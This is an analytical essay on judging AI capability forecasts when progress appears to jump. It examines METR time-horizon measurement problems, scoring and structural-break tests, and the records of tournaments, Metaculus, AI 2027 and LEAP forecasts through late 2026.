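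For rare shifts, the kind of question asked matters more than which forecaster is ahead. ForecastBench has so far asked only yes-or-no questions, and those that have resolved are mostly short-range. Merrill and colleagues found that more capable models did better on questions of this kind, so their results don't conflict with the leaderboard. In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, 31 percent of the questions asked for a full distribution over a quantity. Merrill and colleagues overlook Metaculus when they say that existing evaluations of language models use only yes-or-no or threshold scores.

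The bots did slightly better than the professionals on those numerical questions and slightly worse on the yes-or-no ones, although the comparison included only 27 numerical questions. Several features of the tournament protect bots from very large errors. Every quantity has an upper and a lower bound, and the system rejects a forecast that puts almost no probability between them, so a forecast of seven million times the correct price level would never be scored. The bots are also told what they are forecasting, can read the news, and forecast only a few months ahead.

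Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, argues that since AI now equals the best people on traditional questions, researchers should measure how quickly its performance declines on other kinds. Long-range forecasts of quantities that might grow exponentially are an obvious kind to test. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to add quantile questions to ForecastBench in the autumn of 2026 and hold a new round with superforecasters. If the superforecasters also answer the quantile questions, ForecastBench could compare people and AI on quantities as well as on yes-or-no events. Judging by the measles data, the ranking could depend on whether the institute scores raw numbers or logarithms, and on any upper limit it sets, so it should announce both before the first forecasts arrive.

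## Telling a capability jump from a change in the measurement

Evaluators must show that AI capability jumped before they fault a forecaster for missing the jump. A test score can also rise sharply because of the scoring method, a revision to the test, or test questions that leaked into the training data. A test that has become too easy hides real gains.

### All-or-nothing scores

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues collected dozens of tasks, including arithmetic, on which smaller language models scored near chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities emergent, meaning that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating the smaller models' scores.

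Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring often creates the jump. Suppose a problem has ten steps, a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and only a perfect answer counts. If the steps are independent, the score is $p^{10}$. As $p$ rises from 50 to 70, 80, 90 and 95 percent, the score rises from 0.1 to 3, 11, 35 and 60 percent. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities in one large collection of tasks appeared under two scoring methods, exact match and a multiple-choice grade. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with size. Wei and colleagues had already mentioned that the scoring might create the jump.

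Later work found that the choice of score doesn't explain every apparent jump in capability. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues compared models' test performance with their error in predicting text during training. On several tests, models stayed at chance until that error fell below a certain level and then improved, even under continuous measures such as the Brier score.

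A jump in an all-or-nothing score still matters to someone who needs all ten steps to be right, because a system that scores 60 percent is far more useful to them than one that scores 11 percent. But if $p$ was rising steadily throughout, there was no regime shift, and a forecaster could have predicted the jump by extrapolating $p$ and raising it to the tenth power. A forecaster who missed it can fairly be criticized for extrapolating the score instead of $p$.

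### Contaminated questions

A test is contaminated if its questions or answers were in a model's training data. Suppose a model can solve 40 percent of the problems on a test and has memorised the answers to a random fifth of the test. It scores 52 percent (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4), so a forecast of 40 percent would be 12 points too low even though it matched the model's ability.

New questions of the same difficulty can reveal contamination, where a model has already seen the test questions in training. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) reports such a check for a popular set of school arithmetic problems. Some families of models scored several points lower on the new problems, but the strongest models lost little. Contamination is therefore worth checking for, but the possibility of it is not enough reason to dismiss a jump.

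### How METR estimates the time horizon

The time horizon illustrates most of the other measurement problems, and METR, the research non-profit that publishes it, has documented them unusually well. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines the time horizon as how long people typically take to do tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the system works on them.

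The estimate starts with people. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that this was impossible or unreliable for 29 percent of the tasks, for which METR uses an expert's value instead. Each AI system then attempts every task about six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

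$$\ln\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)}=\alpha_j-\beta_j\log_2 t$$

Here $p_j(t)$ is system $j$'s chance of completing a task that takes a person $t$ minutes. The chance is 50 percent when the right-hand side is zero, so the time horizon is $2^{\alpha_j/\beta_j}$ minutes. If $\alpha_j$ is 4.2 and $\beta_j$ is 0.6, the horizon is $2^7$, or 128 minutes, and the system has a 66 percent chance on a one-hour task and a 24 percent chance on an eight-hour one. To find the doubling time, METR plots the logarithm of the horizon against release dates and fits a straight line.

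METR also publishes an 80 percent horizon, which is 26 minutes in this example. The same two parameters determine both horizons, so the 80 percent figure is not a fully independent estimate, as METR (2026) warned in a note on the method's limitations. A jump in both figures therefore provides roughly the same evidence as a jump in one.

GPT-5's time horizon, the task length at which it had a 50 percent chance of success, was then about 2 hours 17 minutes, but its success varied widely among tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. Such a horizon depends heavily on which tasks METR happened to include.

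### The January 2026 revision

The original data, published in March 2025, showed the horizon of the best systems doubling about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR revised the suite. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. It then retested some older models, whose horizons in minutes changed as follows:

| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
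|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

METR's new task suite showed faster progress than the old one for the same models. From the later GPT-4 to GPT-5, the horizon grew 16-fold on the old suite and 59-fold on the new one. The estimated doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old suite and 131 days on the new one. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and it considers the new suite better overall. Most of the new estimates were within the old margins of error.

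Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared the two suites using seven models with horizons on both. On a logarithmic scale, each unit of difference between models on the old suite corresponded to 1.206 units on the new one (95 percent interval 1.021 to 1.390). That stretch alone would cut a 165-day doubling time to 137 days, most of the way to 131 days. A forecaster who expected 165-day doublings could therefore seem to have missed an acceleration when only the scale had changed.

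The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but this isn't independent support for the old trend. METR hadn't retested the oldest models, so the trend line combined old estimates for those models with new estimates for later ones.

Analysis choices also affect measured capability. In a later note, METR (2026) reported that it had corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. With no new models or tasks, the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent and earlier models' by less.

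### The top of the suite

A test is saturated when the best systems solve nearly everything in it. If the test is scored out of 100, a large gain in ability may then add only a point or two. The time horizon has no such limit, but its margin of error grows very large when a system passes more than half of the longest tasks. The system's 50 percent point then lies beyond the data, and the estimate depends on a few failures and the assumed shape of the curve. The January suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of them.

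In early March 2026, after correcting its curve fitting, METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) notes that the 95 percent interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which spans 3.6 doublings, or nearly 16 months of progress at 131 days per doubling. In May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos at 16 hours or more and said its suite could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. From then on, the suite couldn't have distinguished steady progress from a large jump.

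METR published results from a longer suite in November 2026. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

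The November figure of 3.6 months is good evidence that fast growth continued, but not that it sped up again. It is much shorter than the original seven months, but at about 110 days it falls between the January revision's estimates of 131 days for the period since 2023 and 89 days for the period since 2024.

The update also included tasks that call for judgement, where no program can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. Models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers graded, and scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. The article reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. It also quotes METR's rating of newer models' designs as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, which suggests a less harsh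 verdict than the article reports. Under either verdict, a forecast about "AI research ability" could look right on the software tasks and too optimistic on the judgement tasks.

### What a doubling means

Successive doublings of the time horizon can represent different amounts of improvement, even when measured perfectly. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost linearly elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

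A small gain in ability can move a system's horizon across the flat stretch, so the horizon jumps even though the system's chance of success barely changes on tasks of any length. Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves on held-out tasks, using the Brier score, the logarithmic score and Murphy diagrams. They compared the curves with a variant of METR's method that METR had tried earlier, which gives every system the same slope $\beta$. Their curves beat that variant on all 12 measures, largely because they gave better predictions for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For most individual systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

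The reanalysis still shows an exponential trend. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted each system's estimated ability instead of its time horizon and rescaled the result, they got nearly the same line as METR. The original chart may therefore be a better guide to ability than to human time. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that the line may not stay straight for tasks longer than those in the old suite. Another flat stretch, say between one week and one month, would make the horizon jump with little gain in ability, and a steep stretch would look like a slowdown.

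In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis (2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has equal-sized units in the way that degrees Celsius are equal. If so, we have to choose a scale before we can say whether general capability jumped. This is a good argument against sweeping claims of acceleration, but a weaker one against a forecast of a particular quantity that someone will use, such as the share of week-long programming jobs a system completes.

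The human times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for failed attempts, small numbers of attempts and guessed times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons changed more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

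An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time, because it moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. It can still change the date when the line crosses a threshold. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so if horizons double every 3.6 months, the crossing date moves by more than four months.

Errors that grow with task length change the slope. METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would cause such an error, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test this. If so, those people finished faster than the people who did the easier tasks would have, and the chart understates both the horizons of recent systems and the true rate of growth.

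### Testing for a break in a trend

Suppose the measure is sound and an evaluator wants to know whether the trend broke at date $\tau$. A simple model is

$$y_t=a+bt+\mathbf{1}\{t\ge\tau\}\big(c+d\,(t-\tau)\big)+\varepsilon_t$$

where $y_t$ is the score of a system released at time $t$, or the logarithm of its time horizon. The number $c$ is a one-off jump at the break and $d$ is a lasting change in pace. The evaluator fits the line with and without these two terms and tests whether they reduce the errors by more than chance would.

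The usual test assumes that the analyst chose $\tau$ without looking at the scores. An analyst who searches over every date needs a higher critical value, as with the fluctuation test. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 1993) derives the correction. With two coefficients, no time trend and a search over the middle 70 percent of the data, the 5 percent critical value rises from 6.0 to about 11.7. Trending data like these need their own critical values, but searching still raises them.

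Suppose the scores are 40 times as likely under a break in September 2024 as under an unbroken line. If someone had named that month beforehand, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a break by 40. If an analyst instead picked it from 20 equally plausible months after seeing the scores, and the scores give almost no support to the other 19, the odds are multiplied by the average of all 20 months' factors, which is about 2.

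METR came close to naming a break in advance. *METR Time Horizons* recounts that METR's original report noted progress might have sped up in 2024 to a doubling every three to five months, though only six data points supported this. Later models allow a rough test. Between o3 in April 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 that November, the horizon doubled about every 4.5 months on the old suite and every 5.2 months on the new one. Both are faster than a doubling every seven months, but only the old suite's figure falls within the forecast range. Two models with wide margins of error are too little evidence to show whether the forecast was right, and the forecast didn't specify a suite.

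Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a more careful test. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data on four measures of capability, predicted the later scores, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It chose in advance to judge the curves mainly on their errors over the following six months. Three of the four measures showed clear acceleration: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. The best fit was one line for ordinary models and another for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

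Predicting later scores guards against curves that merely fit the past. But the researchers wrote their list of curves in 2026, when they already knew that reasoning models had done well, so the later scores were not entirely unseen. The split is more convincing because it follows a known technical change rather than a date picked from the chart. The fourth measure, WeirdML, gives models only five attempts at a coding problem and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Epoch AI cautions that the speed-up may be limited to subjects like mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

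Even strong evidence that progress has accelerated doesn't settle how it will continue. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four reasonable growth curves to the time-horizon data. The curves fit about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

The newest claim of a break concerns Anthropic. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded in November 2026 that capabilities there had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding 19 months, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR rejected the idea that this was only a one-off jump. A LessWrong commenter found that a jump at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one also fits the chart well, which implies a different forecast (dprkay, 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*).

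Outsiders can't do much to decide between the two views. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. It would help if each side now published the scores it predicts for the next few models.

### An audit of the evidence

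Costa tried to forecast AI milestones from public data and concluded that the data could not support a forecast without strong extra assumptions. The resulting audit covers 62 AI systems and 12 benchmark versions up to 12 August 2026. Many forecasts rely on a link between computing power and capability, but only seven of the 62 systems had both an estimate of training computation and a METR time horizon. Nineteen of the 27 closed systems had no computation estimate, including every closed system from 2026. None of the 35 systems with downloadable weights had a time horizon.

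The gaps in the data depend on what companies chose to disclose, so they aren't random. A curve fitted to the seven complete cases describes older, closed systems and may mislead about newer ones.

Costa also found that 52 of the 71 substantive measurements, or 73 percent, came from METR's time-horizon programme. By a standard index of concentration, this is equivalent to having 1.85 equally represented sources. Any bias in METR's tasks may affect all 52 results, so they are not independent confirmations of a trend. Costa selected the systems for this analysis, so the percentages describe the audit's sample rather than all AI evaluation.

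When someone joins scores from an old test to scores from its replacement, the choice of scale can determine whether progress seems to speed up. Costa compared six systems on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. On the log-odds scale, a common one for percentages, gaps between systems were about the same size on both tests (slope 0.98). On a logarithmic scale, the gaps were nearly twice as large on MMLU-Pro (slope 1.98). Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10 percent stretch in the gaps would take roughly 23 to 31 systems tested on both versions, assuming the noise and spread of scores stay the same.

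### What question writers should fix in advance

A question writer can prevent many of these disputes by specifying how the result will be measured. For example, the question "Will an AI system have a time horizon of 160 hours by the end of 2027?" should specify the version of the task suite, the success rate (50 or 80 percent), the tools and computing budget the system may use, who does the measuring, and whether the point estimate decides the answer. Claude Opus 4.6 would have passed a 10-hour threshold on its point estimate of 12 hours, but the lower end of its interval was 5.3 hours.

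The writer should then plan for the measure to fail. If the suite can't measure beyond 16 hours, a result of "at least 16 hours" doesn't show whether a model has reached 24. The writer could name a second test or declare the question void in that case, but should choose in advance, before seeing which forecasters would benefit. The writer should also plan for missing results, which can make steady progress look like a pause followed by a jump. METR doesn't test every release, and in the summer of 2026 its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among those without a time horizon.

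When a test suite is revised, the cleanest rule is to keep using the original for existing forecasting questions and set a date after which corrections no longer count. If the original is no longer usable, the organiser can test a set of older systems on both versions and publish a conversion between the scores before any new system's results arrive. The set should cover the whole range of scores, because a revision can lower the scores of weak systems and raise those of strong ones, as METR's did.

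Someone writing a question about a jump should state the old trend, the date the new trend would start, and how large a change counts as a jump. "Progress will accelerate in 2027" is too vague. The writer could instead ask whether the doubling time for systems released in 2027, on a named suite and with at least eight systems tested, will be less than two thirds of the doubling time for 2025 and 2026. Asking for partial-credit scores and results on unpublished problems alongside the headline number would help show whether a sudden rise came from all-or-nothing scoring or contamination.

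## How forecasts of AI capability fared when progress jumped

### A contest on school mathematics

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, ran a contest with prizes for predicting AI systems' best scores on several tests for each year up to June 2025. One test was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, on which the best system then scored 6.9 percent. The forecasters' combined prediction for June 2022 was 12.7 percent. The actual score was 50.3 percent, about what they had expected for 2025.

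The S-shaped curve of test scores can explain part of this miss, but not most of it. On the log-odds scale, the forecasters expected a gain of 0.67 and the actual gain was 2.61, still about four times as large.

The miss also depended on Google announcing Minerva, the model that set the record, at the very end of June. A short delay would have pushed the result past the deadline and made the forecast look far better, without changing what AI could do. The forecasters did overestimate progress on another test, which measured whether image classifiers can cope with deliberately altered pictures.

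### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, collected forecasts between June and October 2022 from 169 superforecasters and subject experts on 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and biological threats. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the best and worst groups of participants differed in overall accuracy by only 0.18 standard deviations, too small a gap to be significant. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant.

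The two groups looked very different on AI. These are the probabilities they gave to the results that AI systems achieved:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (broad knowledge) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

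Each figure in the table is presumably the probability that forecasters gave to AI doing at least that well that soon. If so, a calibrated forecaster's figures would be spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent and would average about 50. If the four outcomes were independent, a calibrated forecaster would average as low as the experts did about 4 percent of the time, and as low as the superforecasters did about 0.1 percent of the time. But all four outcomes depended on the progress of language models, so they are closer to one or two observations than to four. The evidence that both groups were too cautious about AI is good, but weaker than it looks from the table.

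Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, after underestimating it in AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost 7.50 dollars a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 4.50 and the experts' was 3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. A forecaster who inferred from the AI results that all technology moves faster than people expect would have done worse on hydrogen.

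### Rescoring the AI questions

The experts scored better than the superforecasters on the four outcomes above, with an average Brier score of 0.584 against 0.819 and a likelihood ratio of about 65 to one in their favour. This is not enough to show that the experts are better AI forecasters. All four events happened, so the comparison favours whoever gave higher probabilities, which is another case of the forecaster's dilemma.

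Suppose the tournament had also asked about 20 AI advances that did not arrive, and each group had given them its average probability, 9.7 or 24.6 percent. Treating all 24 as ordinary yes-or-no questions gives these scores:

| Measure (lower is better) | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.144 | 0.148 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.518 | 0.494 |
| Bounded score, action thresholds of 2 to 4% | 0.0024 | 0.0010 |
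| Cost to a user with a 2.5% threshold | 63 | 24 |

The superforecasters now win on the Brier score and the experts on the logarithmic score. The experts would win on both with fewer than 19 quiet questions, and the superforecasters would win on both with more than 23. The organiser chooses the number of quiet questions, and that choice can determine the ranking before anyone makes a forecast.

The last two rows favour the experts more clearly. The costs are again 1 for each precaution and 40 for each event that catches the user unprepared. The experts' user takes all 24 precautions. The superforecasters' user takes 23 and skips the Olympiad, because 2.3 percent is just below the threshold. The experts' advantage in both rows therefore comes from one question, and a user with a threshold of 2 percent would have had the same total cost under either forecast. Still, the superforecasters' user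 fairly illustrates the harm an extremely low forecast can do. On the Olympiad question alone, the superforecasters' Brier score is only 14 percent worse than the experts', while their logarithmic score is 54 percent worse.

### Why "no change" is hard to beat

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, individual participants in the tournament failed to beat either of two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was enough for weak evidence of an advantage over the "no change" rule but not over the trend rule.

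The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. Suppose, as an invented example, that 34 of 38 yes-or-no questions are calm and 4 bring a jump. A "no change" rule gives a jump 0 percent on every question and averages a Brier score of 0.105, where lower is better. A thoughtful person gives the four real jumps 10 percent each, half of the calm questions 2 percent and the other half 24 percent, and averages 0.111. The rule scores better because it makes no errors on calm questions, while the person's errors there outweigh the small improvement from giving each real jump 10 percent.

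If other forecasters worry about different questions, combining the forecasts puts the probability for each calm question at about 13 percent. The group's average Brier score is then 0.100, narrowly better than the rule's. Combining helps because a few large false worries raise the Brier score more than many small ones.

The user with a 2.5 percent threshold loses 160 by following "no change", because all four jumps do their damage, but only 21 by following the thoughtful person. Scoring worse than "no change" on average is therefore weak evidence that people's forecasts are useless, at least when most questions involve no jump and most of the losses come from the few that do.

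Extending the trend is a harder baseline to beat. It predicts growth wherever growth is already under way, and much of AI progress has been steady when measured on the right scale. It fails for quantities that have no history, such as the date of an AI's first gold medal.

### Metaculus's record on AI

In 2023, after critics had called its AI forecasts close to chance, Metaculus published an analysis of them. It covered 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 questions about quantities or dates, with about 24,000 forecasts. The platform combines its users' forecasts in two ways. The Community Prediction is a median that favours recent forecasts. The Metaculus Prediction gives more weight to people with good records and then makes the result more extreme, on the theory that crowds are underconfident.

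| | Brier score, yes-or-no questions | CRPS, quantities and dates |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| No-information baseline | 0.250 | 0.172 |

The Metaculus Prediction was 12 percent better than the Community Prediction on yes-or-no questions but 7 percent worse on questions about AI quantities. The adjustment that helped on the yes-or-no questions hurt accuracy where outcomes were surprising. One of the platform's researchers explained in a reply to a reader that the Community Prediction had been overconfident on the AI quantities it forecast worst, and that making those forecasts more extreme made them worse. The Community Prediction's lead on AI quantities was clearer on the logarithmic score, which penalizes overconfidence more heavily.

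The baseline of 0.25 is easy to beat because it comes from answering 50 percent every time. If fewer than 29 percent of the yes-or-no questions resolved yes, a forecaster who always gave that percentage would have matched or beaten the community's 0.207. The sample is also small. Metaculus calculated that even a perfectly calibrated community would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time by luck. The questions covered chip exports, company strategy, legislation and research fashions as well as capabilities, and Metaculus warns in the post that a good record across them may not carry over to any particular AI question. The analysis refutes the claim of "near chance", at least for quantities, but it provides little evidence about sudden jumps.

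Metaculus forecasts also show how much people can learn as an event approaches. In early July 2025, a page from Metaculus (2023) listed January 2026 as the expected date for a publicly available language model to reach Olympiad gold. Unreleased systems reached that standard later in July. In 2022, the tournament's superforecasters had put the chance of a medal by then at 2.3 percent. Much of that error was gone by the summer of 2025, which helps a user who can prepare in weeks but not one who needs years.

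### A scenario that ran ahead of events

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, describes how AI companies might automate their own research and build superintelligence within a few years. In February 2026 its writers graded the predictions that could be checked by the end of 2025. Progress on the quantitative measures had been roughly 65 percent as fast as predicted. At that pace, a milestone predicted for two years after publication would take about three years to arrive.

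The largest error seems to have been in how much AI speeds up programmers. The writers explained that their starting estimate was too high, as they published before METR's study found that AI tools slowed experienced developers down. By February 2026, they thought the speed-up in late 2025 was about as large as they had originally estimated for early 2025. The error was more in the level than in the rate of change, so a forecaster can correct it by lowering the starting point and keeping the predicted growth rate. Lowering the growth rate instead would lead them to underestimate later growth.

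The scenario also gives the leading company too large an advantage, at three to nine months. Its writers estimate that the real gap between the top American companies is two months or less.

A pace of 65 percent is easy to understand, but it isn't a proper score. A scenario follows a single path, so its writers get no credit for doubts they held about it, and an average pace can combine some measures that ran ahead with others that barely moved. The cutoff also excluded the models of early 2026, which several forecasters found surprisingly strong. The writers did not think including them would have changed the grade much.

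### Two time-horizon forecasts from 2026

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest time horizon that an AI system would reach by the end of the year, at a 50 percent success rate on METR's software tasks. The best system at the time managed about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but Cotra set the median at 24 because recent progress might have been faster than that trend. The 20th percentile was 15 hours and the 80th was 40.

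Within weeks of the January forecast, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, though with a very wide uncertainty interval. Cotra gave more weight to the results on individual tasks. The suite had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. In March Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the time horizon would pass 100 hours by December, if anyone could still measure it.

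The choice of trend explains most of the January forecast. METR's revised estimate for the period since 2023 is a doubling every 131 days. At that rate, a time horizon of five hours in November 2025 would reach about 42 hours at the end of 2026. That is just above Cotra's 80th percentile, so a forecaster who fully trusted the recent trend would have been much closer to the March view without any new model. The March figure requires doubling about every three and a half months from the 12-hour estimate, close to the 3.6 months that METR's longer suite indicated in November.

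It is too early to say that the March revision was right. The November results put systems such as GPT-6 Astra at about a working week (40 hours), which matches the January forecast's 80th percentile and is well short of the March median, but the year isn't over and the suite has changed. Which forecast scores better may also depend on the scale. If the medians are taken as 24 hours for January and 100 for March, the January forecast is closer in hours to any result below 62. On a logarithmic scale, which suits a quantity that doubles, it is closer only to results below 49. A final figure of 55 hours would favour January under the ordinary pinball loss for the median, but March under the same loss on logarithms.

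*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel of 339 experts from universities, AI companies and policy organisations who answer monthly questions alongside superforecasters and members of the public. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panellists answered nearly the same question, forecasting the longest horizon at an 80 percent success rate by the end of the year. The figure stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Claude Mythos.

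The measured time horizon had already passed the public's median forecast and was within half an hour of the other two medians, with more than seven months to go. Growing from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December requires a doubling about every seven months, which is METR's original long-run trend. Doubling every 131 days would have given 5.8 hours. The panel seems to have extended a trend carefully, but it used the slower of the two.

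The experts' longer forecast was more cautious than even a doubling every seven months. They gave a 50 percent chance of an eight-hour horizon, at 80 percent success, by 2030, while that trend would reach it in the autumn of 2027. The superforecasters' date of 2028 was closer to their own short-term forecast, and the public's date was 2037.

The AI Futures Project had expected far more than the LEAP experts' 3.4 hours. Progress at the speed of *AI 2027* implied an 80 percent horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. On a logarithmic scale, the experts' forecast will be closer unless the true figure exceeds 20 hours. If the figure falls between 3.4 and 20 hours, a headline such as "experts underestimate AI again" would be correct but could mislead readers about which forecast was closer.

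### Mathematics in the autumn of 2026

Famous open problems are the hardest case for forecasters in this record because they have almost no trend to extend. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a prize for each of seven such problems, and by the summer of 2026 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported on 8 September that OpenAI had resolved a second by showing that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can sometimes "blow up". On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

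OpenAI did not expect its new model to solve any of the six open Millennium Prize problems, the researcher Noam Brown said in The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). The company set the model on all six on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had resolved two of them, and had the Navier-Stokes solution in about 88 hours.

Forecasting platforms had hosted questions about these problems for years. Two of the forecasts below come from Manifold, where people bet play money on *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* and *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* Metaculus users forecast the next solution of any kind, in a question whose figures appear on the page of a related question by isinlor (2020). They also answered a stricter question, *When will an AI system, operating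 independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (Metaculus, 2024). *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) gives Metaculus's estimate for the Riemann hypothesis just before the announcement. The figures for LEAP's superforecasters and the mathematician Terence Tao appear in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

| Date of forecast | Forecasters | Event | Forecast |
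|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Manifold | AI solves a Millennium problem before 2030 | 31% |
| November 2025 | Metaculus (61 people) | Next Millennium problem solved | Median September 2031; one chance in four before October 2028 |
| February 2026 | Manifold | No proof of Riemann by 2028 | 75% |
| June 2026 | Metaculus (17 people) | AI working alone solves one and a journal publishes it | Median December 2035; 26.5% before 2030 |
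| Autumn 2026 | LEAP superforecasters | Another Millennium problem solved by the end of 2026 | 10% |
| October 2026 | Terence Tao | AI-assisted proof of Riemann | 2050 |
| November 2026 | Metaculus | Riemann hypothesis settled | 2035 |

The earlier forecasts hold up better than one might expect. A 31 percent chance before 2030 is a serious warning, and the Metaculus community gave a substantial chance of a solution within three years. Anyone who would act on a 10 percent chance would have prepared. The forecasts specifically about the Riemann hypothesis were much further off, and they stayed far off after Navier–Stokes was solved.

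Some of these numbers are weaker evidence than they look, because only 17 people had answered the strictest question and the Manifold market on Riemann had very few traders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that many Metaculus users don't update their forecasts, so the community's real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035. It had already moved from the 2040s in July, but was still far from 2026.

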